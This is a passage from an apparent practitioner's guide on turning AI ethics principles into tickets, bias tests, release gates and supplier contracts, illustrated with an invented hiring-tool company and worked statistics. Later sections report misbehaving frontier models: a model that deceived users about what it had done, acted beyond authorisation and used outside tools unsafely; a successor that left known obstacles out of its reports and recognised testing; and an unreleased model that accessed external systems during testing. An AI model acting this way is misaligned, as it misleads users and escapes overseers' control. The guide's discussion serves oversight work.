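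Tickets only help if somebody makes time for them. If managers have already assigned all 400 of a team's working hours in a two-week cycle, a 40-hour ticket for the bias test will wait indefinitely unless the head of product takes out something else. The head of product should do this at the planning meeting, because otherwise an engineer will have to choose between the bias test and a feature that a customer is expecting.

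Fitting in with engineers' habits carries a risk. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration*, studied people who did this for fairness work, for example by adopting the numerical measures that engineers already trusted. Those people worried that such tactics might compromise the work. A number is easy to put in a test, so a team may stop thinking about harms it can't count.

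**Explaining who benefits.** Each ticket should name the people it helps. "Applicants returning from sick leave may get lower scores, and they'll never find out why" gives an engineer a better idea of what to check than "Required by Article 9". Documentation can help the engineer who has to fix a fault in somebody else's code. But some requirements exist so that an outsider can check the company, and managers should say so. The developers at the start-up weren't persuaded that their diagrams would help them, and pretending that the diagrams were for their benefit would probably make them trust the next explanation less.

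**Writing checklists together.** In early studies, Deng and colleagues found, teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. By 2024, Madaio and others were describing data scientists and product managers who rewrote the items to suit their own products and tools. A team that writes its own checklist has to discuss what each item means, and the example company's original promise of human oversight never got that discussion. Its design reviews now include four questions, each of which needs a written answer instead of a tick:

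1. Could anyone reject an applicant without opening the CV, including through a customer's own HR software?
2. Which applicants might this change treat worse, and which test would show it?
3. What new information does the tool collect or infer about applicants, and what did the team decide to leave out?
4. How would someone undo a mistake for a single applicant?

The part of the third question about what to leave out comes from *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 people involved in AI systems used against human trafficking. The developers of a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to help distinguish people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers decided that it put workers at too much risk. A reviewer who looks only at the finished tool cannot see that decision, so a later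 team could add photographs without knowing that anyone had objected.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel also think that a checklist alone may be too rigid, since new problems appear during the work. The company can test its list by applying it to an old mistake. The team would have caught bulk rejection with the first question. If it hadn't, it would have needed a better question.

### The fairness requirement as a ticket and a test

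The ticket for the bias test looks like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Run the bias test automatically before each release and after each model update |
| Who benefits | Applicants, who can't see how the tool scores other people; engineers, who find out which change caused a problem |
| Finished when | The test starts by itself, stops a failing version, saves a report, and has caught a version that the team made unfair on purpose |
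| Owner | Lead engineer for scoring |
| Estimate | 40 hours |
| Outside this ticket | Changing the thresholds, which is up to the responsible AI lead |

The deliberately unfair version checks the test itself, because a broken test can also return "pass". An engineer takes 10 points off every score in group B and runs the test. If the result is still "pass", the test is faulty.

The policy requirement becomes a short set of instructions:

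```
score all 2,000 test applications

if any application has no score:
    result is INCOMPLETE
otherwise, if the groups' pass rates differ by more than 5 points
        among qualified applicants or among unqualified applicants:
    result is FAIL
otherwise, if the lowest overall pass rate is below 80% of the highest:
    result is REFER
otherwise:
    result is PASS

save the result, the date, the model version and every score
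```

The test has an "incomplete" result because missing scores may not be random. If the model fails on very long CVs, for example, the test would leave out many older applicants and could pass a tool that treats them badly. The current version gets a "refer" result, which starts the investigation into a low overall pass rate.

Suppose an engineer adds an instruction telling the model to give more weight to recent experience. The new version passes 492 of the 600 qualified applicants in group A (82%) and 300 of the 400 in group B (75%). The difference is 7 percentage points, so the test fails. The engineer removes the instruction and runs the test again, and the difference disappears. Without the test, the team might have learned about the problem months later from an angry customer, or never. In the start-up's terms, meeting the fairness requirement and debugging now have the same goal.

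The 5-point threshold has a weakness that the team should understand before it relies on the result. Suppose a tool passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, so that its true error rates are equal. A test set contains only some of the possible applicants, and chance affects which ones. For the 600 and 400 qualified applicants, the standard error of the difference between the groups' pass rates is:

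√(0.8 × 0.2 / 600 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

A difference of 5 points is therefore a little under two standard errors from zero, and chance alone produces a larger one in about 5% of test sets. The figure is the same for unqualified applicants. Because the test can fail on either group, a perfectly fair tool would fail with about one test set in ten. The test can also miss a real difference. If the true difference among qualified applicants were 7 points, the measured difference would be under 5 points about one time in five.

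Doubling the test set to 4,000 applications would cut false failures to about one in 80, but volunteers and recruiters would cost another €80,000. The company decides to keep the smaller set for now and record the error rates beside the requirement. An engineer who thinks a failure was due to chance can ask the lead to pay for more applications. Engineers may not simply rerun the test, because scores vary slightly between runs and someone in a hurry could repeat it until it passed. The first complete run of each version counts, and the system keeps the results of every run.

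Engineers see only the totals from the 2,000 applications, because if they could read the individual CVs, they might adjust the tool to suit those people without making it fairer to anyone else. For everyday work they have another 300 applications that they can study in detail. That set is too small to detect moderate differences, but a test on it takes only a few minutes, so engineers can catch crude mistakes the day they make them.

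### Is "gap" the right word?

A company that turns its principles into tickets and tests assumes that it settles the principles first and applies them afterwards. Ruster and Davis (2025) dispute this in *The Gaps that Never Were*. They argue that talk of a gap between principles and practices, and of toolkits that bridge it, implies that the two are separate and fixed, and that work moves in a straight line from one to the other. None of this matched what they saw at three start-ups, which were revising their principles and practices together as circumstances changed. Ruster's thesis, *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices*, suggests a hive and a jazz duet as alternative metaphors.

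The organisations in this research wanted to be responsible and were willing to spend time on it. Ruster (2024), in *Integrating ethics into early-stage tech development*, describes taking part in more than 25 workshops with three start-ups and one other organisation between 2021 and 2023, probably as part of the same fieldwork. This is good evidence that principles can develop through work, but much weaker evidence of what would happen in a company where a sales manager wants an exception by the end of the quarter.

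Do-Ngoc and Carmel found something similar among people who all wanted to fight trafficking but worked in different settings. One interviewee, whose organisation ran a chatbot for possible victims, took privacy to mean that nobody should be able to trace a user. The chatbot therefore had no accounts, cleared each conversation after two hours of inactivity, and had a button for leaving quickly in case an abuser was watching. Another interviewee, who investigated traffickers online, took privacy to mean keeping collected data secure, and thought exploiters had no right to privacy. Their jobs had taught them different meanings of the word, so more commitment to privacy would not have made them agree. The interviews can't show how the systems performed, and no trafficking survivors took part.

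For a manager, the most useful part of the paper is its list of four points at which people lose sight of an ethical concern or fail to act on it. Applied to the example company, with invented cases, it looks like this:

| What goes wrong | At the example company | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the concern | No engineer thinks about how illness affects a CV | Asking applicants and employment lawyers while the team is still defining the problem |
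| People notice it but give it little weight | A product manager puts speed ahead of reading CVs, without giving a reason | A written trade-off that others can challenge |
| People want to act but can't, or think it is someone else's job | An engineer has no time to investigate, or assumes that the employer will | Time, authority and clear responsibilities |
| The product includes only part of the solution, or loses it later | A redesign removes the form for reporting errors | A permanent owner, and a record of why the form exists |

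Ethics training helps mainly with the first row. A manager who treats the gaps as one may keep ordering more training when what engineers lack is time.

The other practical difference is whether engineers can question the requirements or only carry them out. Suppose the company's logs show that recruiters at one customer open each CV and reject the applicant three seconds later. The tool meets the requirement because the recruiters open every CV. A manager who only compares practice with the rule will find nothing wrong, but one who expects the rule to develop through use will ask whether three seconds is what the company meant by "review" and will probably rewrite the rule.

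But the sales manager could have used the same idea to excuse bulk rejection, by saying that working with large customers had given the company a more mature understanding of human oversight. The idea that principles develop in practice gives no way to distinguish this excuse from real learning, so the company needs its own. The decision rights already provide most of it. If an engineer or a sales manager thinks a requirement is wrong, the responsible AI lead can change it, with written reasons, before a release that depends on the change. Until then the old version applies, because a rule that can be rewritten to match what the team has already shipped doesn't constrain what the team ships.

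The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* argues that any organisation that acts on a value will narrow it, because it can't take every action the value might support. This raises the questions of how easily the organisation can reverse the narrowing and whether it responds when outsiders complain. The example company narrowed fairness to two comparisons of pass rates between groups. An applicant who thinks the tool undervalues foreign qualifications has a complaint about fairness that both comparisons might miss.

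The company therefore sets aside an hour every three months for engineers and support staff to raise cases where the requirements worked badly, including complaints from applicants. The three-second reviews are first on the agenda, and the foreign qualifications are second.

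## Using the requirements to decide on a release

This autumn the example company has a new version of the screening tool ready for customers, and somebody has to decide whether to release it. The new version has a redesigned page for recruiters but scores applications exactly as the current one does, so the bias test gives the same result, "refer".

The company makes that decision at a release gate, which a system may not pass until it meets stated requirements or someone with authority accepts the shortfall.

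### How a gate works

If every AI system goes through the same review, the reviewers will either rush or cause delays. Grant Thornton, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance, warns that central review bodies become overwhelmed and slow work down without reducing risk. It recommends setting risk criteria centrally, leaving assessments to trained reviewers in each division, and matching the depth of a review to the risk.

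The example company is too small for divisions, but it can still sort its systems by risk. It uses the OECD's measures of severity and likelihood, and treats the law as a minimum. Because the EU AI Act classes the screening tool as high-risk, the company cannot put it in a lower group.

| Risk | Example | Evidence due before release | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Software that summarises staff meetings | A one-page description, including what data the software receives | The team's manager |
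| Medium | A feature that drafts interview questions | The description, and a test on 200 job descriptions for questions an employer may not lawfully ask | An engineer from another team |
| High | The screening tool | Dated results for every requirement, the current list of harms, and a plan for responding to a serious fault | The responsible AI lead |

The team that built a system shouldn't choose its risk group, because a lower group means less work for that team. The organisation also has to reassess a system's group when people start using it differently. If recruiters begin using the meeting software to summarise job interviews, it belongs in the high-risk group, even though its code hasn't changed.

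High-risk systems pass through three gates. At the first, before building anything, the team describes what the system is for and whom it could harm, and writes down the measures and thresholds it will use later. The second gate comes before a pilot with real applicants and requires test results and a working off switch. The third comes before general release and also requires findings from the pilot, such as how long recruiters spent on each CV.

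Each gate has five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The system meets every requirement and goes ahead | The test returns "pass" and the other evidence is complete |
| Restrict | It goes ahead for some users, places or purposes | Explanations are accurate enough in English but not in German, so German-language customers keep the old version |
| Fix | It waits while the team corrects a fault and repeats the test | An engineer removes an instruction that favoured group A |
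| Accept the shortfall | It goes ahead as it is, and a named person signs for the risk | The chief executive allows 30 days to finish a late training record |
| Stop | The company gives up the version or feature | Nobody can find a safe way to offer bulk rejection |

Accepting a shortfall is the outcome most open to abuse. Whoever signs off on it should record a reason and an end date, or a temporary exception will last for years. If someone asks to extend the same exception a third time, the company has in practice changed its requirement, and the responsible AI lead should either openly rewrite the requirement or refuse the extension.

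Missing evidence has to count as a requirement not met. Otherwise the easiest way through a gate is to skip the test.

### How certain is the ratio?

The tool passed 560 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 440 of the 1,000 in group B. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.786, just below the company's threshold of 0.8. A different 2,000 applicants would have given a slightly different ratio, and a confidence interval shows how much the ratio could vary by chance.

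The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise a long way above one, which makes its errors lopsided. The standard error of the logarithm is:

√((1 − 0.44) / 440 + (1 − 0.56) / 560) = 0.0454

The natural logarithm of 0.786 is −0.241. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

−0.241 ± 1.96 × 0.0454 = −0.330 to −0.152

Converting these back from logarithms gives an interval of about 0.72 to 0.86. If the company repeated the test with many sets of applicants, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true ratio.

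The whole interval is below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the groups. But the interval includes 0.8, so the test can't settle whether the true ratio is above or below the threshold. The head of product would be right to say that nobody has shown the ratio to be below 0.8, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could correctly reply that nobody has shown it to be above 0.8 either, and that it might be 0.72.

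The outcome therefore depends on which number the company uses. The last two columns of the table show how often each rule would lead to an investigation of two other tools, one a little below the threshold and one a little above it, assuming that the true pass rate in group A is 56%.

| Rule: investigate if this is below 0.8 | This version | Tool with a true ratio of 0.75 | Tool with a true ratio of 0.85 |
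|---|---|---|---|
| The measured ratio (point estimate) | 0.786: investigate | 92% | 8% |
| The lower end of the interval | 0.72: investigate | Over 99% | 71% |
| The upper end of the interval | 0.86: don't investigate | 27% | Under 1% |

If the lower end counts, the burden of proof falls on the company, because the tool would need a measured ratio of about 0.87 to avoid an investigation. A measured ratio of 0.73 would be enough if the upper end counts, which puts the burden on the applicants.

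Counting the upper end also makes it easier to avoid an investigation by testing too few people, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval. With only 100 applicants per group, the company could pass 56 people in group A and 33 in group B, a ratio of 0.59, and still not have to investigate. Under the lower-end rule, a small test makes an investigation more likely, so a team has a reason to test more people.

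The company can't realistically wait for certainty. If the ratio stayed at 0.786, the company would need more than 24,000 applicants in each group to get an interval that excluded 0.8. At €30 per volunteer, that would cost about €1.5 million.

As it happens, the company's requirement already counts the measured ratio, because it says "below 80%" and doesn't mention an interval. The people who wrote it may not have noticed that they were choosing. The company keeps this rule, since the only consequence is an investigation, and the lower-end rule would have the lead investigating most tools with a true ratio of 0.85. It adds a sentence to remove any doubt:

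> The measured ratio on all 2,000 applications decides whether there is an investigation; the report also gives the 95% interval.

The company has to choose the rule before testing, just as it has to choose the threshold. A team that picks the most convenient rule after seeing each result is in effect using the upper-end rule, regardless of its written policy, because any version that passes under either of the other rules also passes under the upper-end rule.

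### The decision on the screening tool

The lead hires recruiters who took no part in the original test to reread all 2,000 applications with the employment dates hidden, which uses up the year's €20,000 budget for unexpected investigations. The new recruiters agree with the first ones about everyone except 10 people in group A and 50 in group B, whom they consider qualified. The first recruiters had marked these people down for career gaps. The tool had mostly done the same, passing only 2 of the 10 in group A and 10 of the 50 in group B.

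| Qualified applicants who pass | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement | 480 of 600 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | None |
| After rereading | 482 of 610 (79.0%) | 330 of 450 (73.3%) | 5.7 points |
| After the fix | 486 of 610 (79.7%) | 351 of 450 (78.0%) | 1.7 points |

The difference of 5.7 points is above the company's limit of 5, so a version that had only needed an investigation now fails a requirement. The head of product wants to release the new recruiter page anyway and correct the scoring later, but only the chief executive can accept the shortfall. The engineers think a fix will take three weeks, and the chief executive decides the page can wait that long.

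Holding back the new version does not help applicants, though, because the version already in use has the same fault. The lead therefore restricts the version in use. Until the fault is fixed, any application with a career gap of more than a year goes to a recruiter without a score.

The engineers then change the tool so that the model reads how long each job lasted but not its dates. When they repeat the test, the error rates match closely and the overall ratio rises to 0.82, so the organisation releases this version. The ratio's interval runs from 0.75 to 0.89, which includes 0.8, so the lower-end rule would have required the lead to start another investigation with no money left to pay for it.

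### Looking again after launch

The decision depends on facts that can change, so the lead records that an update to the supplier's model, a launch in another country, or the passing of a year would reopen it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its policy for severe risks from its most capable models, similarly commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

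Monitoring can reveal a change that nobody announced. The screening tool doesn't record applicants' ethnicity, so the company can't calculate the ratio from everyday use, but it can monitor the share of all applicants who pass. A fall in that share from 50% to 38% in the week after a supplier's update would be a good reason to rerun the bias test that day and to suspend scoring if the result is "fail". The fall alone wouldn't show which applicants were affected.

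Some faults appear only in use. Testing before launch would not have revealed that some recruiters reject applicants three seconds after opening their CVs, because the volunteers' applications never reached a busy recruiter.

### From Seoul to a threshold

Developers of the most capable models also have release gates, partly because they promised the UK and Republic of Korea governments in Seoul in 2024 that they would set risk thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised to assess risks continuously and to hold back any model whose risks they could not contain. Some have since weakened their pledges to pause.

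The signatories did not agree on a common, precise definition of the thresholds, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. Each company was to write its own definition, with input from outsiders such as governments, before a summit in France early the next year. Two companies could therefore keep the promise while releasing models with very different levels of risk.

OpenAI's framework, for example, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. For most of these risks, the company sorts models into three tiers.

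A model reaches the highest cyber tier if, with tools but without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Hardened systems have been deliberately strengthened against attack, so a model that found one such flaw in a poorly protected website would fall well short. A model can also reach the tier by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

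This is much more specific than "AI should be secure", but two experts could still disagree about how many systems count as "many". OpenAI therefore decides in advance which test results would indicate that a model may have reached a tier. It then considers other evidence, such as attacks by expert testers, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. Some discretion is probably unavoidable, because nobody can test a model on every critical system, but it also lets a team with a launch date dispute the judgement.

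OpenAI treats some uncertainty about a model's abilities as a reason for caution. It takes a single measurement as a minimum, since better tools or techniques may bring out more ability, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This resembles using the lower end of the interval in the bias test. The stricter rule makes more sense here because wrongly treating a model as below the threshold could lead to deaths, which is worse than spending money on needless safeguards.

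Two of the four risks have much less developed thresholds. OpenAI has no settled tiers for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may handle that risk better than testing before release. Most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory and may change substantially.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, an older policy that it keeps alongside the newer one. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. Under the newer framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose risk after safeguards is above an acceptable level. The decision therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, which is harder to measure than what the model can do.

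Part of the voluntary promise has also become a legal duty. OpenAI wrote the newer framework to comply with frontier AI laws, including California's. It is also the public summary of the safety framework that the company keeps under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### Gates before release

A model that is good at hacking can do damage while its developer is still testing it, whereas a hiring tool does little harm until it scores a real applicant. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It had stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's,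 for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI also added what it describes as a "blocking" alignment evaluation before its own staff can use a model. Alignment here means how well a model does what people want it to do.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

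### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, the day it published that argument, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold.

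Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had got worse in two areas. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, by continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company chose to work on the safety of later models instead.

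This is a good example of a company keeping to its release requirements under commercial pressure. But it is a single case, which Zeff calls rare, and it followed a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving across the industry. A company might be more willing to cancel a launch when the public is already worried.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November makes the case harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is similar to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra back.

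GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much more deceptive, in which case both decisions were consistent, or OpenAI may have judged the later model less strictly. The tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* don't show which explanation is right, because they describe a model's capabilities and set no maximum rate of deception. If OpenAI published such a limit before testing, outsiders could check each model against it.

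The new model also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that tests will become more misleading over time, so a similar score may mean that a newer model is less safe. This is a serious problem for any gate, because test results are only useful if a system behaves the same way after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using other evidence as well, including monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that put a model under stress.

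### Going round the gate

A survey of the wider technology industry is less encouraging. EY (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, polled leaders at US technology companies and found that 85% put getting to market quickly ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI, and that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. The first figure may only show that leaders object to the word "exhaustive", since most products would never reach customers if vetting had to be exhaustive. The second is more worrying, because those projects could be released without anyone checking them against the requirements.

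In the same poll, 45% of technology executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the previous 12 months. The poll doesn't show that the unapproved projects caused the leaks. EY sells advice on AI, so it benefits when readers conclude that their oversight is too weak.

A release check works better if it doesn't depend on people remembering to use it. The example company's release software now blocks a version from going to customers unless it finds a complete test report for that exact version and the decision of whoever has the authority to make it. In an emergency, such as a security hole that needs closing overnight, the head of product can override the check by typing a reason. The software immediately sends the reason to the responsible AI lead, and the missing tests are due within two working days.

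When a department buys its own AI tool, the finance team won't pay the invoice until someone has classified the tool by risk. Through this check, the company also discovers tools already in use, such as three in its marketing department.

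## Applying principles to AI bought from another company

The example company's release software can block a faulty version of the screening tool, but it has no control over the language model inside, which the supplier could change between the company's releases. The company also knows little about how the supplier trained the model, so it can't use its own records to check whether the model meets a principle such as "AI should learn from representative data".

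Many organisations have to buy AI because they cannot develop their own. This was true of five of the seven US cities in the interview study *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024).

### How responsibility moves along the supply chain

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought somebody else should deal with it. One, who had built a translation demo from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying software framework and expected the client who deployed the service to handle biased translations. Another, who worked on general-purpose tools, compared this to making the equipment that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun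 barrels.

Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity saves a lot of effort, but it encourages engineers to treat harm as outside their part. Engineers filling in ethics checklists often have to predict how people will use the finished product, which they may have no way of knowing. Engineers were more attentive to harm when they knew their customers or feared for their reputation, and one company cancelled a contract after the press reported what the customer was doing.

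The interviews predate the widespread use of bought language models, but the pattern is still familiar. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another. Suppose the screening tool marks down an applicant with a foreign degree. The employer blames the software, the example company blames the model, and the supplier says it never sold a hiring tool. Although all three are right, the applicant has nobody to complain to.

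### Dividing a requirement

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives a sensible rule for dividing work between firms. A task belongs to whichever firm has the information, ability or opportunity to do it, or has substantially more of these than the other firms involved. The example company uses this rule to divide each requirement that depends on the model.

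| Requirement | What the supplier must show | What the company can test | What neither can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates must not differ too much between groups | Its own bias tests, and which model version they covered | Pass rates on the 2,000 test applications | Which training texts caused a difference |
| Explanations must name something that affected the score | Known faults, such as invented reasons | Whether the score falls when a tester deletes what the explanation names | The model's complete reasoning for one applicant |
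| The supplier must not train on applicants' CVs | A contract term, and an independent audit of how it stores data | Very little | That no copy exists anywhere |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an employer that uses a system may be unaware of risks its suppliers created. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not know that it created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several firms' products work together. Questioning the supplier helps only with the first. For example, the company also buys a parser, a program that extracts text from CVs. If the parser puts the dates from a two-column CV in the wrong order, the model may read a steady career as a series of gaps. Both products could pass their makers' tests, so the company would find this fault only by testing the whole tool.

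The last column of the table exists because AI components don't stay separate. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares the result to a blended soup, whose ingredients nobody can easily recover. Even a supplier that opened all its files might be unable to trace the source of one applicant's low score. The company should therefore replace claims like "trained on unbiased data" on its website with something it can check, such as its test results. If it can't accept the remaining uncertainty, it shouldn't buy the model for this purpose.

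### Questions to the supplier

In the OECD's grouping, the example company is a builder of AI systems when it sells its tool and a user when its marketing staff buy a writing assistant. Its model supplier both builds AI and provides an input to other firms' products.

The OECD suggests that users of high-risk systems ask the developers which standards they have committed to, which serious harms they have found, how they rank those harms, what they have done about them and on what timeline, how they track the results, and whether they will help remedy harm. The example company can ask its model supplier the same questions, and should be ready to answer them for employers. The OECD also advises firms to tell suppliers about their own policies. If the company explains that its tool helps to reject job applicants, the supplier can warn it about a known weakness, or about a term of use that forbids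 this.

Suppliers should be screened before any negotiation, through what the OECD calls pre-qualification. The company requires a fixed model version, written notice of changes, and no training on applicants' data, and it won't discuss price with a supplier that can't meet these conditions. The screening comes first because once engineers have spent four months building on a model, people will find reasons to accept the supplier's terms.

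The EU AI Act guarantees buyers less information than they might expect. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines almost exactly the example company's position under the Act. The firm that builds the hiring tool is responsible for its compliance, even if another firm trained the model. The model's developer must give that firm only high-level documentation of the model, its development and the origins of its data. Details of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices go only to regulators. The standard documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice largely keeps this division. The Act leaves the two firms to deal with the remaining gaps through a written agreement.

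Punzi and colleagues, working with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, broke the Act's requirements for such a tool into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. A buyer that forwards all 488 to its supplier will probably get marketing copy back. The company can answer most of them itself, for instance by removing details from CVs and recording how the scores change, and send its supplier only the twenty or so that the supplier alone can answer.

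### Reading the answers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that US state and local governments give to AI vendors. The study scored 39 completed forms and included interviews with 19 vendors and public employees. Vendors were best at describing what their product was for. Of the 39 forms, 22 got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Another 10 named the type of data but seldom its source. 21 vendors reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number.

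Many vendors treated the form as advertising, partly because the governments' coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. They also worried about legal risk and competitors. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that such a form works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. When a vendor reports "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", the buyer should ask which cases it tested, who judged the answers, and what happened in the other 10%. Vendors may answer more frankly under a non-disclosure agreement, which the OECD also suggests.

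A system card usually contains more evidence, but much of it may concern other uses. Someone at the example company should check that the card covers the exact version on offer, look for tests in German as well as English, and note any fault that could matter in hiring. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra gave incomplete reports on its own work. This is a reason to test the model for misleading explanations of scores before signing a contract, though it doesn't prove that the model would write them.

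When a supplier won't answer questions, the OECD recommends turning to academic studies, safety ratings or reports by campaign groups while continuing to ask. Some suppliers are too small to have the answers. The parser's supplier, an invented firm of five people, has never run a bias test and can't afford one. The OECD suggests giving small suppliers training or resources, and checking whether the buyer's own purchasing practices make the work harder. The company could run the parser on its test applications and share the results, which would help both firms more than a long questionnaire.

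### Contract terms and a way out

The written agreement should make the supplier's answers contractual duties. The company wants the right to test the model and publish the results, prompt warning of serious faults, help in investigating complaints, and notice before the model changes. In its experience, tests take one week, an investigation two weeks and a repair three, and customers need two weeks to try the new version. That adds up to eight weeks if nothing goes wrong, so the company asks for 90 days' notice, with the old and new models both available throughout.

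A large AI developer may refuse to change its standard terms for a firm of 400 people. The OECD suggests offering long-term orders in return for better conduct, or approaching the supplier together with other customers, as far as competition law allows. It also recognises that only a few firms develop general-purpose models and that a buyer may be unable to leave its supplier. A buyer that has to stay should record the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and revisit the decision when circumstances change.

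The example company tests a second supplier's model in advance so that it can switch if necessary. The extra test is cheap because the company has already paid the 2,000 volunteers, but it can reuse their CVs only if they agreed to let another firm process them. If both models become unusable, the company can suspend scoring.

It also checks for unannounced changes. Every morning, its software scores the same 50 applications and compares the results with the previous day's. Scores normally vary by no more than 2 points, so if several move further, the responsible AI lead calls the supplier and orders the full bias test.

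### When the supplier replaces the model

In the spring, the supplier announces that it will withdraw the model in 90 days and offers a successor. The company reviews its requirements to identify which results depended on the old model.

| Requirement | What the company does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates must not differ too much between groups | Reruns the full bias test | Every score comes from the new model |
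| Explanations must name something that affected the score | Scores the same CVs twice, then reruns all 400 cases | The test assumes that repeat scores vary by no more than 2 points |
| The recruiter must open each CV before the Reject button becomes active | Monitors reading times after launch | The button is unchanged, but more persuasive explanations may lead recruiters to read less |
| The supplier must not train on applicants' CVs | Rereads the terms | The new model may come with different ones |
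| A rejected applicant can report an error | Nothing | The form doesn't use the model |

Before running the bias test, the engineers adjust the cut-off score on their 300 development applications. The new model gives higher scores on average, so the old cut-off would let far more people through. The test then gives these results:

| Applicants who pass | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A | 486 of 610 (79.7%) | 500 of 610 (82.0%) |
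| Qualified, group B | 351 of 450 (78.0%) | 355 of 450 (78.9%) |
| Unqualified, group A | 78 of 390 (20.0%) | 82 of 390 (21.0%) |
| Unqualified, group B | 110 of 550 (20.0%) | 95 of 550 (17.3%) |
| All, group A | 564 of 1,000 (56.4%) | 582 of 1,000 (58.2%) |
| All, group B | 461 of 1,000 (46.1%) | 450 of 1,000 (45.0%) |
| Ratio of B's pass rate to A's | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The differences among qualified applicants and among unqualified applicants are both below 5 percentage points, but the ratio has fallen below 0.8, so the result is "refer" and the lead has to investigate.

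An engineer suggests that the fall is due to chance. The gap between the groups' overall pass rates has grown by 2.9 points, from 10.3 to 13.2. If each model had scored a different set of 2,000 people, the standard error of that change would be about 3.1 points, and the engineer could well be right. But both models scored the same people, so most of the luck in choosing applicants cancels out, and only those whose result changed add to the uncertainty. In group A, 39 people gained a pass and 21 lost one. In group B, 20 gained one and 31 lost one. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is approximately:

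√(39 + 21 + 20 + 31) / 1,000 = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

The change is nearly three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

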